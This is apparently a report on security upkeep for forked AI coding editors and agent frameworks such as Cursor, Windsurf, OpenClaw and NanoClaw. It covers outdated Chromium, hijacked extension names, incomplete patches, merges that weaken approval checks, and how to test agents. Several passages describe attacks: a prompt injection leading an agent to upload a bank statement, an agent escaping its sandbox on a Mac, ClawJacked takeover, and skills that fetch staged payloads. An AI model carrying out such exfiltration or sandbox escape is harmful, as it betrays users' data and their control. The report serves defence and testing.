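Cursor, another AI editor forked from VS Code, was late with the same fix. In 2025 the security company OX Security reported that both editors were built on VS Code 1.99.3, when the current version was 1.103.2. Their version of Chromium was six major releases behind and had at least 80 known vulnerabilities. Attackers had already used several of these against other programs.

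By October the total had grown to at least 94 known flaws published since the editors' last Chromium update in March, according to OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten*, which also estimated that the two editors together had 1.8 million users. To show that the flaws mattered, the company built a working attack on one of them, CVE-2025-7656.

The attack begins when the victim clicks a deep link, which opens Cursor with a prompt to open a page in its built-in browser. The page creates a JavaScript function with about 40,000 arguments and calls it repeatedly until Chromium's JavaScript engine tries to compile it for speed. The number of arguments is too large for part of the compiler's arithmetic, and the program crashes. The harmful code is on the web page, so a scan of the prompt would not find it.

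In OX Security's tests, the attack worked on old versions of VS Code with the vulnerable Chromium and on what were then the latest versions of Cursor and Windsurf, but failed on the current VS Code. This is good evidence that the outdated Chromium caused the crash rather than the forks' own changes, since old versions of VS Code don't have those changes and crashed too.

The test showed only a crash. OX Security argues that an attacker could use the same memory error to run code and steal passwords or source code, but it did not demonstrate this. The claim is plausible, since OSV rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and describes possible memory corruption. The figure of 94 counts known flaws in a version of Chromium, not working attacks on an editor. OX Security's earlier report cautioned that a browser flaw may not apply to a desktop program.

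The company reported its findings to both vendors on 12 October. Windsurf had not replied by publication. Cursor replied that it considered "self-DOS" (a crash that users cause themselves) out of scope.

Cursor's security team gave a fuller answer in a forum thread, *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs*, started by the user vndre. The team acknowledged that Cursor had inherited publicly known flaws and expected to release fixes by the end of October. It had found no way to attack Cursor without user action, and pointed out that Cursor asks for approval before it uses the browser. This lowers the risk, but most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

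Vndre's copy of Cursor, built on 20 October, still had Chromium 132, so Cursor's release delay was at least 97 days. Cursor 2.0 followed on 29 October, but KomodoSec (2025) found no mention of a newer Chromium in the 2.0 release notes. A user in the forum thread later found Chromium 138.0.7204.251 in the latest Cursor. It is unclear whether that update met Cursor's deadline.

A fork's outdated base can also block fixes to other software. In *Outdated VSCode Extensions May Contain Known CVEs*, a Cursor user explained that the fixed version of Microsoft's Python extension required a newer version of VS Code than the one Cursor was built on. Users therefore had to keep the vulnerable extension or do without it.

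### Why the editors lag and where they stand now

An article from the Eclipse Foundation argues that VS Code's monthly releases force a fork's owner either to fall behind or to pay a team to keep up. The foundation hosts Theia, a rival platform for building editors, so it has a reason to stress the cost, but Cursor's staff describe a similar problem. In a 2026 forum thread, *Request*, they said that each new version of Electron can break things, so they prefer to let VS Code adopt it first. They once moved directly to Electron 42 and had to undo the change because of upstream bugs.

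A fork's developers can backport a fix, applying it to the older code they already use instead of taking a whole new version. VSCodium, a community build of VS Code, did this in February 2026 for a serious Chromium flaw, CVE-2026-2441, according to Warp2Search's *VSCodium 1.109.41146 Released to Patch Critical CVE-2026-2441 Vulnerability in Chromium*. VSCodium changes much less of VS Code than Cursor does, which probably makes backporting easier.

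Windsurf became Devin Desktop on 2 June 2026 and now seems to keep up well with security fixes. Devin lists VS Code 1.141.2 and Electron 43.8.3 in its 8 November release, and another Electron update with Chromium security fixes four days later.

Cursor updates its VS Code base in jumps. When a user asked about the aging VS Code 1.99.3 in 2025, staff replied that they had no fixed timeline for updates (gabrielws, in *Cursor Still on VSCode 1.99.3*). Cursor later announced a move to 1.105.1, but a user in the same discussion objected that this number covered only the extension interface. Another user complained in *Urgent* that the 1.105 base was five months old. In mid-July 2026 Cursor moved to 1.128, which was then current. It was still on 1.128 on 13 October, and staff later confirmed that nothing had changed and gave no date for the next update.

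Cursor may have current security fixes despite its old base, because its staff say they backport fixes continuously. Outsiders can't easily check this, since Cursor's code is closed and its version number doesn't show which fixes its developers have added. They would have to test the current version for particular flaws, as OX Security did in 2025.

### Fixed versions that users do not install

Cursor updates itself by default, so most users should get a security fix soon after it is released. If a company pins Cursor to one version so that an update can't disrupt its work, its machines can go without the fix for months. The company then has to notice when a newer release fixes a security flaw in the pinned version.

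Backslash Security's *The Three Feeds of Cursor's Security Fixes* (2026) shows why security fixes can be hard to track. Cursor announces some fixes with CVE numbers, some only in its own security advisories and others only in ordinary release notes. In July 2026, a company that followed only CVE numbers would have concluded that version 3.0 was safe, but Cursor's advisories described a flaw without a CVE number that was fixed in version 3.1.2.

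That flaw let an agent escape from Cursor's sandbox on a Mac. The agent could replace a project's copy of Python with a script of its own. When Microsoft's Python extension later tried to run Python, it ran the script outside the sandbox, with all the user's privileges.

Even a company that knew about the fix could have misread the version numbers. Cursor released version 3.11 on 10 July and fixed the flaw on 14 July, but numbered the fix 3.1.2 because it belonged to an older line of releases. An automatic check would treat 3.11 as newer than 3.1.2 and pass a machine that had never received the fix. When Backslash Security wrote its report on 29 July, Cursor had not said publicly which main-line release first included the fix.

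### Recommended extensions that did not exist

Forks can also inherit settings that were safe upstream but become dangerous in the fork. VS Code, for example, recommends Microsoft's Azure Pipelines extension when someone opens a file called `azure-pipelines.yaml`. Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and ByteDance's Trae copied VS Code's list of recommended extensions along with the rest of the code.

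Microsoft's licence does not allow these forks to use its extension marketplace, so they use Open VSX, a public registry run by the Eclipse Foundation. Some of the extensions the editors recommended had never been published there. Anyone could register the missing names and upload malware, which the editors would then recommend.

The security company Koi registered several of the names before an attacker could. Koi's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk* describes how the company uploaded empty extensions labelled as placeholders. More than 1,000 developers installed them anyway, including over 500 who installed the one for the PostgreSQL database. The extensions had no functions and no icon, so developers evidently trust their editor's recommendations.

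Koi reported the problem to the vendors in late November 2025, and Cursor had fixed it by 1 December. Google twice closed the report without a fix before reopening it on 26 November. It removed 13 extensions a month later and marked the problem as fixed on 1 January 2026. Koi never received a reply from Windsurf, but Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* includes Windsurf among the vendors that released a fix. Koi's account is first-hand, but Windsurf could have fixed the list without telling Koi.

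Cleaning up the list did not fix a related problem. In July 2026, Pluto Security examined how forks import a user's extensions from VS Code. The forks it tested read the extensions' names and downloaded whatever had those names on Open VSX, instead of copying the extensions already on the computer.

Pluto Security registered the name of a real extension with more than 115,000 installations in Microsoft's marketplace and uploaded a harmless substitute. Cursor imported the substitute without a warning, and Windsurf, by then renamed Devin Desktop, also gave no warning in a similar test. Amazon's Kiro warned users but showed the familiar publisher name instead of the account that had uploaded the file. The substitute was downloaded 288 times in six days. Some of these downloads may have been automatic, so fewer people may have been affected.

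Somebody else had already used the method on a larger scale. Pluto Security found 150 popular extension names that throwaway accounts had registered on Open VSX, nearly all within a few days. None of the extensions contained malware yet, but many would now run whenever the editor started. Imported extensions update automatically by default, so the accounts' owners could have sent users malware in a later update without the users doing anything. Open VSX removed all 150. Pluto Security was still waiting for the editors' developers to respond when it published its findings.

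### Outdated OpenClaw installations

OpenClaw's developers often fix flaws quickly, but owners who run it themselves have to install the fixes. On 29 January 2026, version 2026.1.29 fixed three serious flaws. One let an attacker take over an agent if its owner clicked a malicious link.

Soon afterwards, SecurityScorecard searched the internet for OpenClaw control panels that anyone could reach. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that the company found them at 28,663 addresses in 76 countries and judged 12,812 to be open to remote takeover. Most of the installations were running versions from before the January fix.

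The headline figure of 40,000 comes from a different search. SecurityScorecard first searched for the title of OpenClaw's web page and found 24,034 installations. It then searched for the page's icon and found 40,214, of which 23,505 had an active control panel. Some of the increase came from the better method and some from new installations during the study, so the increase does not measure how fast OpenClaw was spreading. The count of 28,663 is lower than 40,214 partly because it covers only addresses with exposed control panels, not every installation found.

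The 12,812 vulnerable installations make up 45% of the exposed addresses. That share is hard to reconcile with the finding that most installations ran versions older than the fix, unless some old versions had other protection or the scan couldn't identify every version. Large scans also usually infer a flaw from a version number without attempting the attack. The figure is best treated as a rough estimate of how many owners were in serious danger.

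An installation that is hidden from the internet, and so can't be counted by internet scans, can still be vulnerable. The Hacker News describes ClawJacked, a flaw that let any website attack an OpenClaw Gateway on a visitor's computer. A script on the web page connected to the Gateway and guessed its password, with no limit on attempts. It then registered as a trusted device, which the Gateway approved automatically because the connection came from the same machine. The attacker could then control the agent.

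OpenClaw released a fix for ClawJacked in less than 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25 on 26 February. After that, almost all the patch lag for people using the original program was the time they took to install the fix. Keeping up meant updating often, however. The Hacker News lists security fixes in five releases in the four weeks after 29 January, so an owner who last updated at the end of January would have missed all five.

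SecurityScorecard searched for OpenClaw's own page title and icon, so its scans would probably have missed derivatives with a new name and design. Customers of a hosted edition should ask the operator whether it runs version 2026.2.25 or later, or has added the ClawJacked fix to an older version. The developers of a reimplementation such as ZeroClaw would have to check whether their program also trusts every connection from the same machine.

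### When the first fix is incomplete

A fork that applies a fix promptly can still be vulnerable if the fix was incomplete. *Beyond the Patch* examines such a case in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. PraisonAI can load extra tools from a `tools.py` file in the folder where it is running. Vulnerable versions ran the code in this file even if the operator had not allowed local tools, so an attacker who could influence the file could run their own code.

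PraisonAI's developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-40287, by requiring the operator to turn on local tools first. But another part of the program, which lets a template replace an agent's usual tools, loaded the same kind of file without this check. This second flaw later received its own number, CVE-2026-44334.

*Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) tested both routes with a harmless `tools.py` that left a marker whenever it ran. The table shows the results with local tools turned off.

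| PraisonAI version | Route in the original report | Route through template overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Open | Open |
| 4.6.31 | Blocked | Open |
| 4.6.32 | Blocked | Blocked |

Someone who repeated only the original attack on version 4.6.31 would have concluded that PraisonAI was safe. Garware also ran each test with local tools turned on to confirm that the marker appeared when it should, because a broken test could otherwise have looked like a successful fix. The tests called PraisonAI's loading functions directly, so they show that the route was open but do not reproduce a complete attack from outside.

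The case also shows that a fork's maintainer can't always rely on published version numbers. The advisory history lists 4.5.139 as the first release with the original fix, but Garware found that the new check was missing from that package and first appeared in 4.5.140. A maintainer who merged changes only up to 4.5.139 would have had no protection.

Garware found a similar error for CrewAI, another agent framework. Vulnerability databases implied that any release after 1.10.2rc1 was safe from a flaw that let an agent write files outside its permitted folder. The flaw was still present in 1.11.0 and gone in 1.11.1.

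Garware chose these examples deliberately, and only PraisonAI had a second open route, so they cannot show how common incomplete fixes are. Shi and colleagues found that about a tenth of the MCP server fixes they examined were incomplete. Fork developers may also have added their own routes to the vulnerable code, and upstream's fix won't cover those.

### Copies of the leaked Claude Code

Unlike most forks, copies of Claude Code's leaked source have an upstream that neither publishes its code nor allows others to use it. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic uploaded the original code to a public software registry on 31 March 2026, instead of only the finished version that computers run. The company blamed human error in packaging and said the leak exposed no customer data or credentials.

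The leak gave developers the source code for Claude Code as it was that day. Anthropic kept fixing the program but had no reason to publish the source code for those fixes, so someone maintaining a leaked copy can't merge them as they could with OpenClaw. They would have to learn about each fix from release notes or from changes in the finished program, then write their own version. Fixes that Anthropic didn't announce would be easy to miss.

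They also have no permission to distribute the result. When GitHub disabled repositories at Anthropic's request, people using copies from those repositories lost their source of updates. The copies on their computers would still run, with whatever flaws they had.

Attackers can also easily hide malware in leaked copies, because users can't compare a copy with an authorised release of the source code and already expect to get it from a stranger. Attackers readily exploited similar demand with fake trading tools on ClawHub.

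### Staying behind to keep a discontinued agent

When a maintainer abandons a fork, its users stop getting security fixes. The program may work as well as before, so they can easily overlook this. The same can happen to some users of a product that is still maintained, if it removes a part they want to keep.

In July 2026, the developers of Windsurf's original agent, Cascade, added a guided tool for moving its memories, workflows and automatic scripts to a newer agent, Devin Local. They removed Cascade on 8 September. Devin told users to continue their existing conversations in Devin Local through a prompt in the editor.

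This was more orderly than abandoning the repository, but anyone who wanted to keep Cascade had to stay on an older version. Devin Desktop fixed a flaw in Restricted Mode, which limits what an untrusted project can do, on 16 September, and added Electron security updates in October and November. Users who kept Cascade received none of these fixes.

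## Bringing updates into a customised agent

When an owner merges upstream's changes into a customised agent, Git may stop until the owner decides how to resolve a conflict, which takes time. The merge may also finish normally but leave the agent doing the wrong thing, which can do much more harm.

### Two edits to one function

Suppose an agent uses this function to decide when to ask its owner for approval:

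```python
def needs_approval(action):
    if action.kind == "delete":
        return True
    return False
```

The agent asks before it deletes anything, and never otherwise. The owner also wants to approve emails, so they change the second line. Meanwhile, upstream changes the same line to cover payments. Git has no way to choose between the two versions, so it stops and marks the place in the file:

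```
<<<<<<< owner
    if action.kind in ("delete", "email"):
=======
    if action.kind in ("delete", "payment"):
>>>>>>> upstream
```

This is a merge conflict, so the owner at least knows where to look. The merged line should list all three actions. An owner in a hurry who keeps their own line loses the new check on payments, and one who accepts upstream's line loses the check on emails.

Now suppose the owner had made a different edit. The agent kept asking about temporary files, so the owner added two lines that skip approval in a folder called `scratch`. Upstream gave the agent a tool for uploading files and added a check for it lower down. The edits are on different lines, so Git combines them without stopping:

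```python
def needs_approval(action):
    if action.folder == "scratch":    # the owner's edit
        return False
    if action.kind == "delete":
        return True
    if action.kind == "upload":       # upstream's edit
        return True
    return False
```

The owner only wanted fewer questions about deleting temporary files. In the merged version, the agent can also upload anything in `scratch` without asking, so a prompt injection could make it copy a bank statement there and send it to a stranger. Upstream's tests would probably pass, because its developers have no reason to test a folder with that name. The owner has no test for uploads, a feature that did not exist when they wrote the exemption.

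*Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (2021) calls the first case a textual conflict and the second a dynamic conflict. It also describes compiling conflicts, in which the edits merge cleanly but the program no longer builds. In 2026, a user of NanoClaw, the small agent introduced earlier, reported one in which a skill's file merged automatically into version 2 but used names that existed only in version 1 (NanoClaw News, *NanoClaw Daily Digest*, 2026).

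Dynamic conflicts are the hardest to find, because they show only in the program's behaviour. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) proposes generating tests automatically from each side's version and running them on the merged one. In its example, two developers notice that a program cleans up spaces in a text twice. Each deletes a different one of the two calls, so the merged program doesn't clean up spaces at all. A generated test passes on both developers' versions but fails on the merged one.

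### A merge that lost 13 tools

A NanoClaw user described a real dynamic conflict in *The Upstream Merge* (2026). They had forked the program on 8 February and spent eleven days adding sub-agents, scheduled briefings and other features. By then the upstream repository had gained 47 commits, which changed 83 files and added more than 13,000 lines.

The user ran an ordinary Git merge and resolved the visible conflicts by taking upstream's structure and adding their own features to it. The code compiled and the service started, but the assistant answered only partly or not at all. The merge had removed the point where the user's code found the sub-agents. Upstream had also moved its tools into a separate program that included only 7 of the user's 20 tools, and the other 13 were missing with no error or warning.

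Repairs took three days. The user and Claude Code moved all 13 tools to the new program in one sitting and spent much of the remaining time on a redesign. Upstream's new structure let each sub-agent have its own container, so the user could delete 114 lines of custom code. The user was pleased in the end, but someone who used those tools less often might not have noticed for weeks that they were gone.

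### What each update strategy costs

Changes are safest in settings, instruction files or add-ons, which updates to the program normally leave alone. But these let the owner change only what the developers have made adjustable, and an update can still break the connection between the program and an add-on. This happened to OpenClaw around versions 2026.4.24 to 2026.4.29. According to OpenClaw's own account, some installations got stuck trying to repair their plugins' dependencies, and people went back to older versions.

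Owners who have changed the code itself can merge every release as it comes out. Each merge is usually small, and if something breaks, there are fewer changes to search for the cause. But the work never stops, and for OpenClaw before version 2.0 it would have meant a merge every day or two, including the faulty April releases. A merge can also be large after a short gap, as the NanoClaw user found after eleven days.

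A third strategy is to take only the security fixes, using Git to copy individual commits (cherry-picking). This takes little work at first because most fixes are short, but it gets harder as the two versions grow apart. *Refactoring-Aware Patch Integration Across Structurally Divergent Java Forks* (2025) describes how renamed methods and moved classes can stop a fix from applying directly. Somebody then has to work out what the fix does and write an equivalent. The owner also has to recognise which commits are security fixes, because developers don't always announce them.

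A fork can drift from the original project by leaving out upstream changes, even when each omission does no harm at the time. *MOVis* (2026) describes an example from LinkedIn's copy of Apache Kafka, a system for passing data between programs, which separated from the original in June 2022. The upstream developers later simplified their code by removing a method. LinkedIn's copy kept the method, although the change would apparently have worked there without modification. Each such omission makes the fork slightly less like the code for which upstream developers write later fixes.

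The last strategy is to start from a clean copy of upstream and reapply the owner's changes. The work involved depends more on how many changes there are than on how far the fork has fallen behind, so this strategy suits someone with a few changes and a very old fork. But the owner has to redo every change at each update, even those Git would have merged correctly, and loses any change that nobody wrote down.

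### Evidence from ordinary software forks

The best figures on changes that are never passed from one fork to another are for ordinary software, and the data was collected in 2025, before OpenClaw and most of its derivatives existed. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 2.9 million forks of popular GitHub projects. This is a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who compared copied skills. Only 3,820 of the forks had at least ten stars, a commit in the past year and 100 commits of their own.

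Only 6.92% of the commits made in these forks appeared in a pull request to the original project. Fork owners therefore have to maintain nearly all their changes themselves through every later update. The original project accepted 90% of the pull requests it received. People probably submit the changes most likely to be accepted, but an owner whose change is useful to others could save a lot of work by offering it.

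The evidence is less direct for changes going the other way. Zhu and colleagues found that 72.9% of the total delay in spreading a change through a family of forks came from reaching the forks. They also reviewed 153 cases in which a security fix in one project seemed to be missing from a related one, and confirmed 83 (54%) as potential vulnerabilities. Their software selected these cases because a fix looked both useful and missing, so 54% is not the share of forks that lack security fixes.

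Merging updates isn't always possible. In 2025, for example, a serious flaw affected several forks of a Rust library for unpacking archives. The developers of the most widely used fork, tokio-tar, had effectively abandoned it without telling its users, who could get the fix only by moving to another fork.

### NanoClaw's skills and recipe

NanoClaw's developers ask every user to fork it, so they have had to design for this problem. According to NanoClaw's guide to customising, every change should be a skill, which in this project contains its own code and installation steps. A fork is then a set of skills with a "recipe" that records which ones it has and how they fit together.

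A good NanoClaw skill mostly adds things, such as new files or a line at the end of an existing file, and avoids rewriting existing code. Upstream's edits are then less likely to overlap with the owner's. Each skill should also include a test for every place where it touches the rest of the program, so that the test fails if an update moves something. Such tests would have made the 13 missing tools easy to catch.

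The approval function would need a more careful test. A test that only checks whether the agent can delete scratch files without asking would pass both before and after the faulty merge. To catch the error, the test would have to go through every kind of action and check that only deletion gets special treatment in `scratch`.

Users can edit the code first and have a coding agent turn their edits into a skill later. Until then, the design gives them little help, and the guide says it can't protect changes made directly to the core.

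The project has also become more cautious about letting AI combine code. In March 2026 Cohen described skills as instructions that Claude followed to merge example code into each user's copy and resolve any conflicts. By October, updates to the standard skills for messaging services and model providers copied in the latest files instead. Copying is more predictable, but it overwrites any edits the owner has made to those files by hand.

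### How a NanoClaw update works

Owners update NanoClaw by running a skill called `/update-nanoclaw` in a coding agent. According to its documentation, they should not use Git's ordinary `pull` command. NanoClaw records the exact code installed by each approved update, and will not start if the code has changed in any other way.

The skill first makes a backup and creates a second working copy of the code. It merges upstream's changes there, unless the owner has asked for particular commits. The coding agent resolves any conflicts in the second copy, with instructions to preserve the owner's intentional changes (Tessl's *update-nanoclaw*). The skill then refreshes the installed add-ons, builds the program and runs the tests. The running agent does not change until all these steps have succeeded and the owner has confirmed the update.

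The skill waits until then to stop the agent, save its databases and settings, and switch to the new code. Some updates also require the owner to act, such as by changing a setting, and the agent stays off until they do. One release listed in Releasebot's *NanoCo Release Notes* had eight changes that needed action from some users. Finally, the skill restarts the agent and checks it. If a check fails, the skill restores the old code and data.

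These precautions work well against failed builds and crashes. The final checks confirm that the service is running, its connection file exists and one simple command works. The agent in *The Upstream Merge* was running and processing messages, so it might well have passed all three. Catching silent errors therefore depends on the quality of the tests written by the owner and the upstream developers. The documentation sensibly advises sending a test message on every channel after the update, but trying each custom tool would also be worthwhile.

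### Rebuilding changes from a written guide

NanoClaw has a second skill, `/migrate-nanoclaw`, for forks that have moved far from upstream. It reapplies the owner's changes to clean upstream code. Tessl's *migrate-nanoclaw* reproduces the skill's instructions in full.

In the first stage, the coding agent compares the fork with the version it started from. Smaller, cheaper models read the differences and suggest what each was for, and the agent asks the owner about any that are unclear. It then writes a guide that lists the purpose of each change, the files involved and how to make the change again. A simple entry might be an instruction to change the assistant's name from Andy to Bob. The entry for an unusual change, such as translating outgoing messages through a particular service, also needs to include the code.

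In the second stage, the agent makes a backup, gets a clean copy of upstream and reinstalls the standard skills. It follows the guide one change at a time, asking the owner what to do if upstream has substantially rewritten a file. It then builds and tests the result, and can run it with the owner's real data before the switch.

Recording intent could prevent the error in the approval example. If the guide says "don't ask before deleting temporary files", an agent working on the new code can put the exemption inside the check for deletion, so uploads will still need approval. But a model given only the owner's two lines could easily record the intent as "never ask about the scratch folder", and the rebuilt agent would then have the same fault as the merged one. The owner's review of the guide is therefore the most important step, and probably the easiest to rush.

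The instructions also omit the step of committing the rebuilt changes before the agent deletes the temporary copy and moves the installation to that copy's last commit. An agent that followed the instructions literally would install plain upstream code, which would build without errors. A capable agent would probably notice the omission, and the backup would still contain the original changes, but owners should check after the switch that their features are present.

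Undoing a migration may require restoring the databases as well as the code, although NanoClaw's summary says that one Git command is always enough because the migration moves only code. The new program uses the owner's real databases once it starts, and the documentation for ordinary updates warns that resetting the code leaves the databases in their new format. Owners should therefore copy their data folders before they migrate.

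The migration skill first replaces itself with the newest upstream version and then follows that version's instructions. Users get the latest corrections, but anyone who took over the upstream repository could also give instructions to a coding agent on every user's machine. In April 2026, an automated audit by Snyk, published in skills.sh's *migrate-nanoclaw* (2026), rated the skill a medium risk for a similar reason.

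Neither skill could handle NanoClaw's largest change. Version 2 was a complete rewrite, and the project told users of version 1 to move to a fresh copy using a separate script, which copies their data and leaves decisions that need judgement to Claude. NanoClaw had reached version 2.0.69 by late May 2026, so anyone who had forked it in February needed this script within a few months.

### Whether AI makes private forks cheap

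Cohen's case for private forks depends on AI doing most of the maintenance. Neither NanoClaw nor any independent group has published a success rate for NanoClaw's updates or migrations. There are too few user reports to estimate one, and people are more likely to write about a merge that went wrong than one that worked.

The closest measurements are of single merge conflicts. *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) tested models on 7,938 conflicts from 1,439 projects in 11 programming languages. The best models matched the developers' own resolution in fewer than 60% of cases. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) cites an earlier test of five rule-based tools, none of which resolved more than a fraction of the conflicts.

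The 60% figure is almost certainly too low for a current agent. The models dated from 2025 and were given at most 20 lines on either side of a conflict, whereas an agent can read the whole project and run its tests. Schesch and Ernst also counted a correct answer as wrong if its code differed from the expected code in more than comments and spacing. But the test included only conflicts that Git had marked, so it doesn't measure how often a model would notice the upload problem in the approval function.

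AI clearly reduces the effort of typing out the changes, as the 13 tools moved in one sitting show. The owner still has to find out what is broken, decide what they want and check the result. A private fork also has only one user to notice its faults.

A further drawback is that agents may copy security flaws from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, November 2026) tested this. In its first experiment, agents were given 96 tasks, each to write a new web application in a project that already contained others, which the agent didn't need for the task. On average over three models, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure was 3.4 percentage points lower when the existing applications had security flaws, and 4.4 points higher when they were secure, than when the project was otherwise empty.

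The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. In each task, an agent had to rewrite a deleted piece of code where a memory error had once occurred. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe or unsafe. Across five models, the share of secure answers was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

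The 35.4-point loss is not typical of everyday work, because the researchers chose places with a known danger and a similar piece of code to copy. Most agent harnesses are also written in languages such as TypeScript and Python, where such memory errors are rare. The web applications are closer to agent harnesses in that respect. But an owner's changes usually have to fit into the surrounding code, as in the C and C++ tasks, so the effect on a fork could be larger than in the first experiment, though neither experiment involved merging.

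The wording of the request also affected the results. GLM 5.3 lost 9.0 points from insecure neighbouring code when told to follow the existing style, compared with 4.5 without that instruction. A warning not to copy bugs removed the loss for Claude Opus 5 but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. NanoClaw's skill for making changes follows existing patterns and conventions (NanoClaw's *Customize*). This is normally good practice, but it could spread a flaw in an outdated fork.

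A fork that has missed a security fix may become less secure as an agent adds features to it. Each new feature can contain its own version of the flaw, and merging upstream's fix later won't correct those copies. Owners can reduce this risk by merging security fixes before they ask for new features. Starting from clean upstream should help for the same reason, though a migration guide that quotes old code could bring the flaw back.

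A separate review is also worthwhile. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to look for bugs in their own insecure code, the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases. They often had the knowledge to avoid the mistake but didn't apply it while writing. Such a review would still miss about three in ten flaws, and this figure doesn't measure how many false alarms it would raise in sound code.

### Long-term support releases

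Upstream developers can reduce the work involved in all these strategies by changing less. A long-term support (LTS) release receives fixes, but no new features, for a long and stated period. Owners can then install security fixes with little risk to their own changes, and put off the larger move to a new version until it suits them.

After the faulty April releases, OpenClaw's developers promised an announcement about long-term support (LTS) in May. On 30 July they introduced a more modest arrangement. OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* describes monthly "extended-stable" releases, which receive security and reliability fixes from newer versions. The first, 2026.6.33, was based on version 2026.6.11. Each release is supported until the next one comes out, and for at least a month. OpenClaw calls this a step towards official LTS, but an owner who wants to stay supported still has to move to newer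 code almost every month.

Security fixes do seem to reach OpenClaw's releases. The security company Trail of Bits found 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, two of them high-severity. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's own report, both the new version 2026.8.1 and the extended-stable version 2026.7.33 included the fixes.

These releases mainly help people who customise OpenClaw through settings and add-ons. OpenClaw's *Release channels* says they are available only as a finished package, and that the updater doesn't support them for installations built from source code. The owner of a fork could still copy the fixes by hand. If the fork dates from about the same time as the release, this should be easier than adapting the fixes from the newest code. NanoClaw has no equivalent, because its stable channel follows the newest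 release.

Even people who use the package have to install these updates themselves, because OpenClaw can notify them of an update but never applies it automatically. If owners of a fork explicitly choose the ordinary stable channel in the updater, OpenClaw switches from their source code to the standard package, and the agent runs without their changes.

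## Testing and containing a modified agent

Tests show how a modified agent behaves in the situations its owner has tried, and containment limits the damage it can do in all the others. Both start with a record of the agent's components, because a test result applies only to the version tested.

### Recording the agent's parts

Two people can run the same release of OpenClaw with different models, instructions and permissions, and their agents may behave quite differently. An inventory should therefore record each of these separately, as well as the program's version number.

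| Part | What to record | Changes the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version and reasoning settings | Changes the provider makes under the same name |
| Program | Git commit, uncommitted edits and versions of the packages it uses | Code that the program downloads while it runs |
| Instruction files | A hash of every file that loads | Text behind a link, such as a shared document |
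| Tools and add-ons | Version and hash of local ones, address of remote ones | New code on a remote server |
| Memory | A dated copy | Text in a conversation that is still open |
| Permissions | The settings file, sandbox options and standing approvals | Access that the owner has given the agent in other services |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so comparing hashes reveals an edit. *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of security tools for OpenClaw that checks the hashes of the main settings file, AGENTS.md and SOUL.md. (These are not the Liu and colleagues who ran the Moltbook experiment.) The paper's list leaves out MEMORY.md and USER.md. The agent is supposed to rewrite those files, so hash checks would raise an alarm after many ordinary sessions. Dated copies that the owner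 can read and compare are more useful for these files.

A matching hash also doesn't prove that the agent is using the file. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skill can change the PATH setting, which tells the computer where to look for programs. The agent then calls a familiar command and runs a different program, while the original remains unchanged on the disk.

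### Pinning and its limits

Pinning keeps each part at the version in the inventory, which stops updates the owner didn't ask for. ClawSecure's *OpenClaw Security Audit Finds 41% of Skills Have Vulnerabilities*, a press release from a company that audits skills, reports 661 code changes across about 2,890 popular skills. Some of the changes added suspicious behaviour to skills that had looked safe. The company doesn't say how many, but frequent changes of any kind are a reason to pin.

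A pinned tool's behavior can still change. If an owner pins an MCP server that fetches weather forecasts, the server's code stays the same, but whoever runs the website it fetches them from can add a prompt injection. A pinned skill can also download new code each time it runs. Pirch and colleagues call this a staged payload, and it worked on all three agents where they could test it.

Pinning also blocks security fixes, so every pin needs a date when the owner will check for a newer version and test it.

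### What a regression test needs

A regression test repeats a task with a known correct outcome to see whether a change has broken anything. With an agent, the test should check what happened on the computer rather than rely on the agent's report, which may be wrong.

After a merge, for example, the approval function described earlier let the agent upload anything in its `scratch` folder without asking. To test for this, the owner could put a fake bank statement with a unique marker in the workspace, then send the agent an email with hidden instructions to copy the statement to `scratch` and upload it to a test server. The agent fails if the marker reaches the server without an approval prompt.

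The owner should run this test on clean upstream code as well as on the merged version, with the same model, settings and memory. Otherwise a failure might have nothing to do with the merge. The owner should also do one run with approvals off and a plain request to upload the file, to confirm that the test server detects uploads.

Even then, a pass may only mean that the model ignored the email, so the faulty approval rule was never applied. Another model might obey the email. A simpler test should therefore call the approval function directly with an upload from `scratch`. This test doesn't involve a model, so the result is the same every time and one run is enough.

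The owner also needs ordinary tasks in the test set, such as deleting a temporary file without a prompt, because an agent that refused to do anything would pass all the security tests.

Pirch and colleagues' experiment is a good model for the technical set-up. They installed each agent on its own virtual machine and saved a clean snapshot of the machine. Before every run they restored the snapshot, started the agent and attached a monitor to the operating system's kernel. The monitor recorded events such as file changes as they happened, since an agent may later erase the evidence. It also had to follow every program the agent started, including those in Docker containers, which don't run as part of the agent's own process.

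Changes to memory need a test that spans two sessions. Niu and colleagues restarted the agent after each attack on its memory and then held a harmless conversation to check whether the planted instruction still had an effect. To avoid sending real emails and documents, they gave the agent a simulated version of Google's office services that logged every request.

Starting each test from a clean snapshot makes runs comparable but hides changes that build up over time, so owners of agents that learn should also test a copy with the agent's current memory.

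### How many runs are enough

Suppose a modified agent takes a harmful action in 2% of runs of some test. The chance that one run is clean is 0.98, so the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once, that number has to be 0.05 or less:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The owner therefore needs 149 runs. Smaller tests usually miss the problem.

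| Runs | Chance of seeing the harmful action at least once |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 20 | 33.2% |
| 50 | 63.6% |
| 149 | 95.1% |

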